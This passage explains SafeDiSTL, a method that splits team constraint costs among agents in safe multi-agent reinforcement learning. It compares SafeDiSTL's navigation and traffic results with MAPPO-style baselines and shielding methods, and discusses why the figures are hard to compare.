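When a constraint applies to the whole team, the two both give every agent the same cost, whoever caused the violation. *SafeDiSTL*, published in October 2026, addresses this weakness. It assigns a cost only when a violation exceeds the worst one so far in the episode, then divides that cost among the agents in proportion to how strongly each agent's action affects the worst violation. It calculates this sensitivity by differentiating through a model of the dynamics. If four agents have sensitivities of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first receives 75% of the cost.

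In the navigation test, four agents had to pass two rows of obstacles and gather at a destination. The constraint was to stay close enough together to communicate throughout the episode. The table shows averages over six training runs:

| Method | Return | Constraint satisfied | Goal reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 130 | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114 | 57% | 53% | 33% |
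| MACPO | 90 | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| SafeDiSTL | 125 | 55% | 72% | 44% |

The Lagrangian team still broke the constraint in 43% of episodes, so the fall in return from 130 to 114 does not measure how much return is lost by satisfying it. The team's return averaged about 102 in the episodes that broke the constraint and 123 in the episodes that satisfied it. Staying together may have helped the agents through the gaps in those episodes, or the layouts may have been easier.

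The design of the cost function made a large difference. A version that assigned every agent the same cost at every step satisfied the constraint in 90% of episodes, but its return fell to 40. Dividing costs among agents according to their responsibility for them didn't always help. In a traffic-control test, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, while a version that divided the same costs equally completed 79% and kept congestion almost as low.

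These figures can't be ranked against those from the filter studies because the constraint here is communication range and the rewards have different units. A single violation also makes the whole episode count as a failure, whereas Choi and colleagues report the share of recorded data with a violation, which can be tiny even if many episodes contain one.

A fair comparison needs the same tasks and measures. Guo and colleagues found their method safer and more successful than MAPPO-Lagrangian on all six of their own team tasks. For single agents, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes two constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both had negative returns on all eight tasks with moving objects and still broke the rules several times per episode on most of them.

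When a fixed obstacle blocked the direct route, however, dynamic shielding had no violations but earned a return of only 20.2, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned 33.0 and 34.1 with 0.9 and 6.4 violations per episode. The shield had an exact model of the environment, which the constrained learners did not use, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of filtering.
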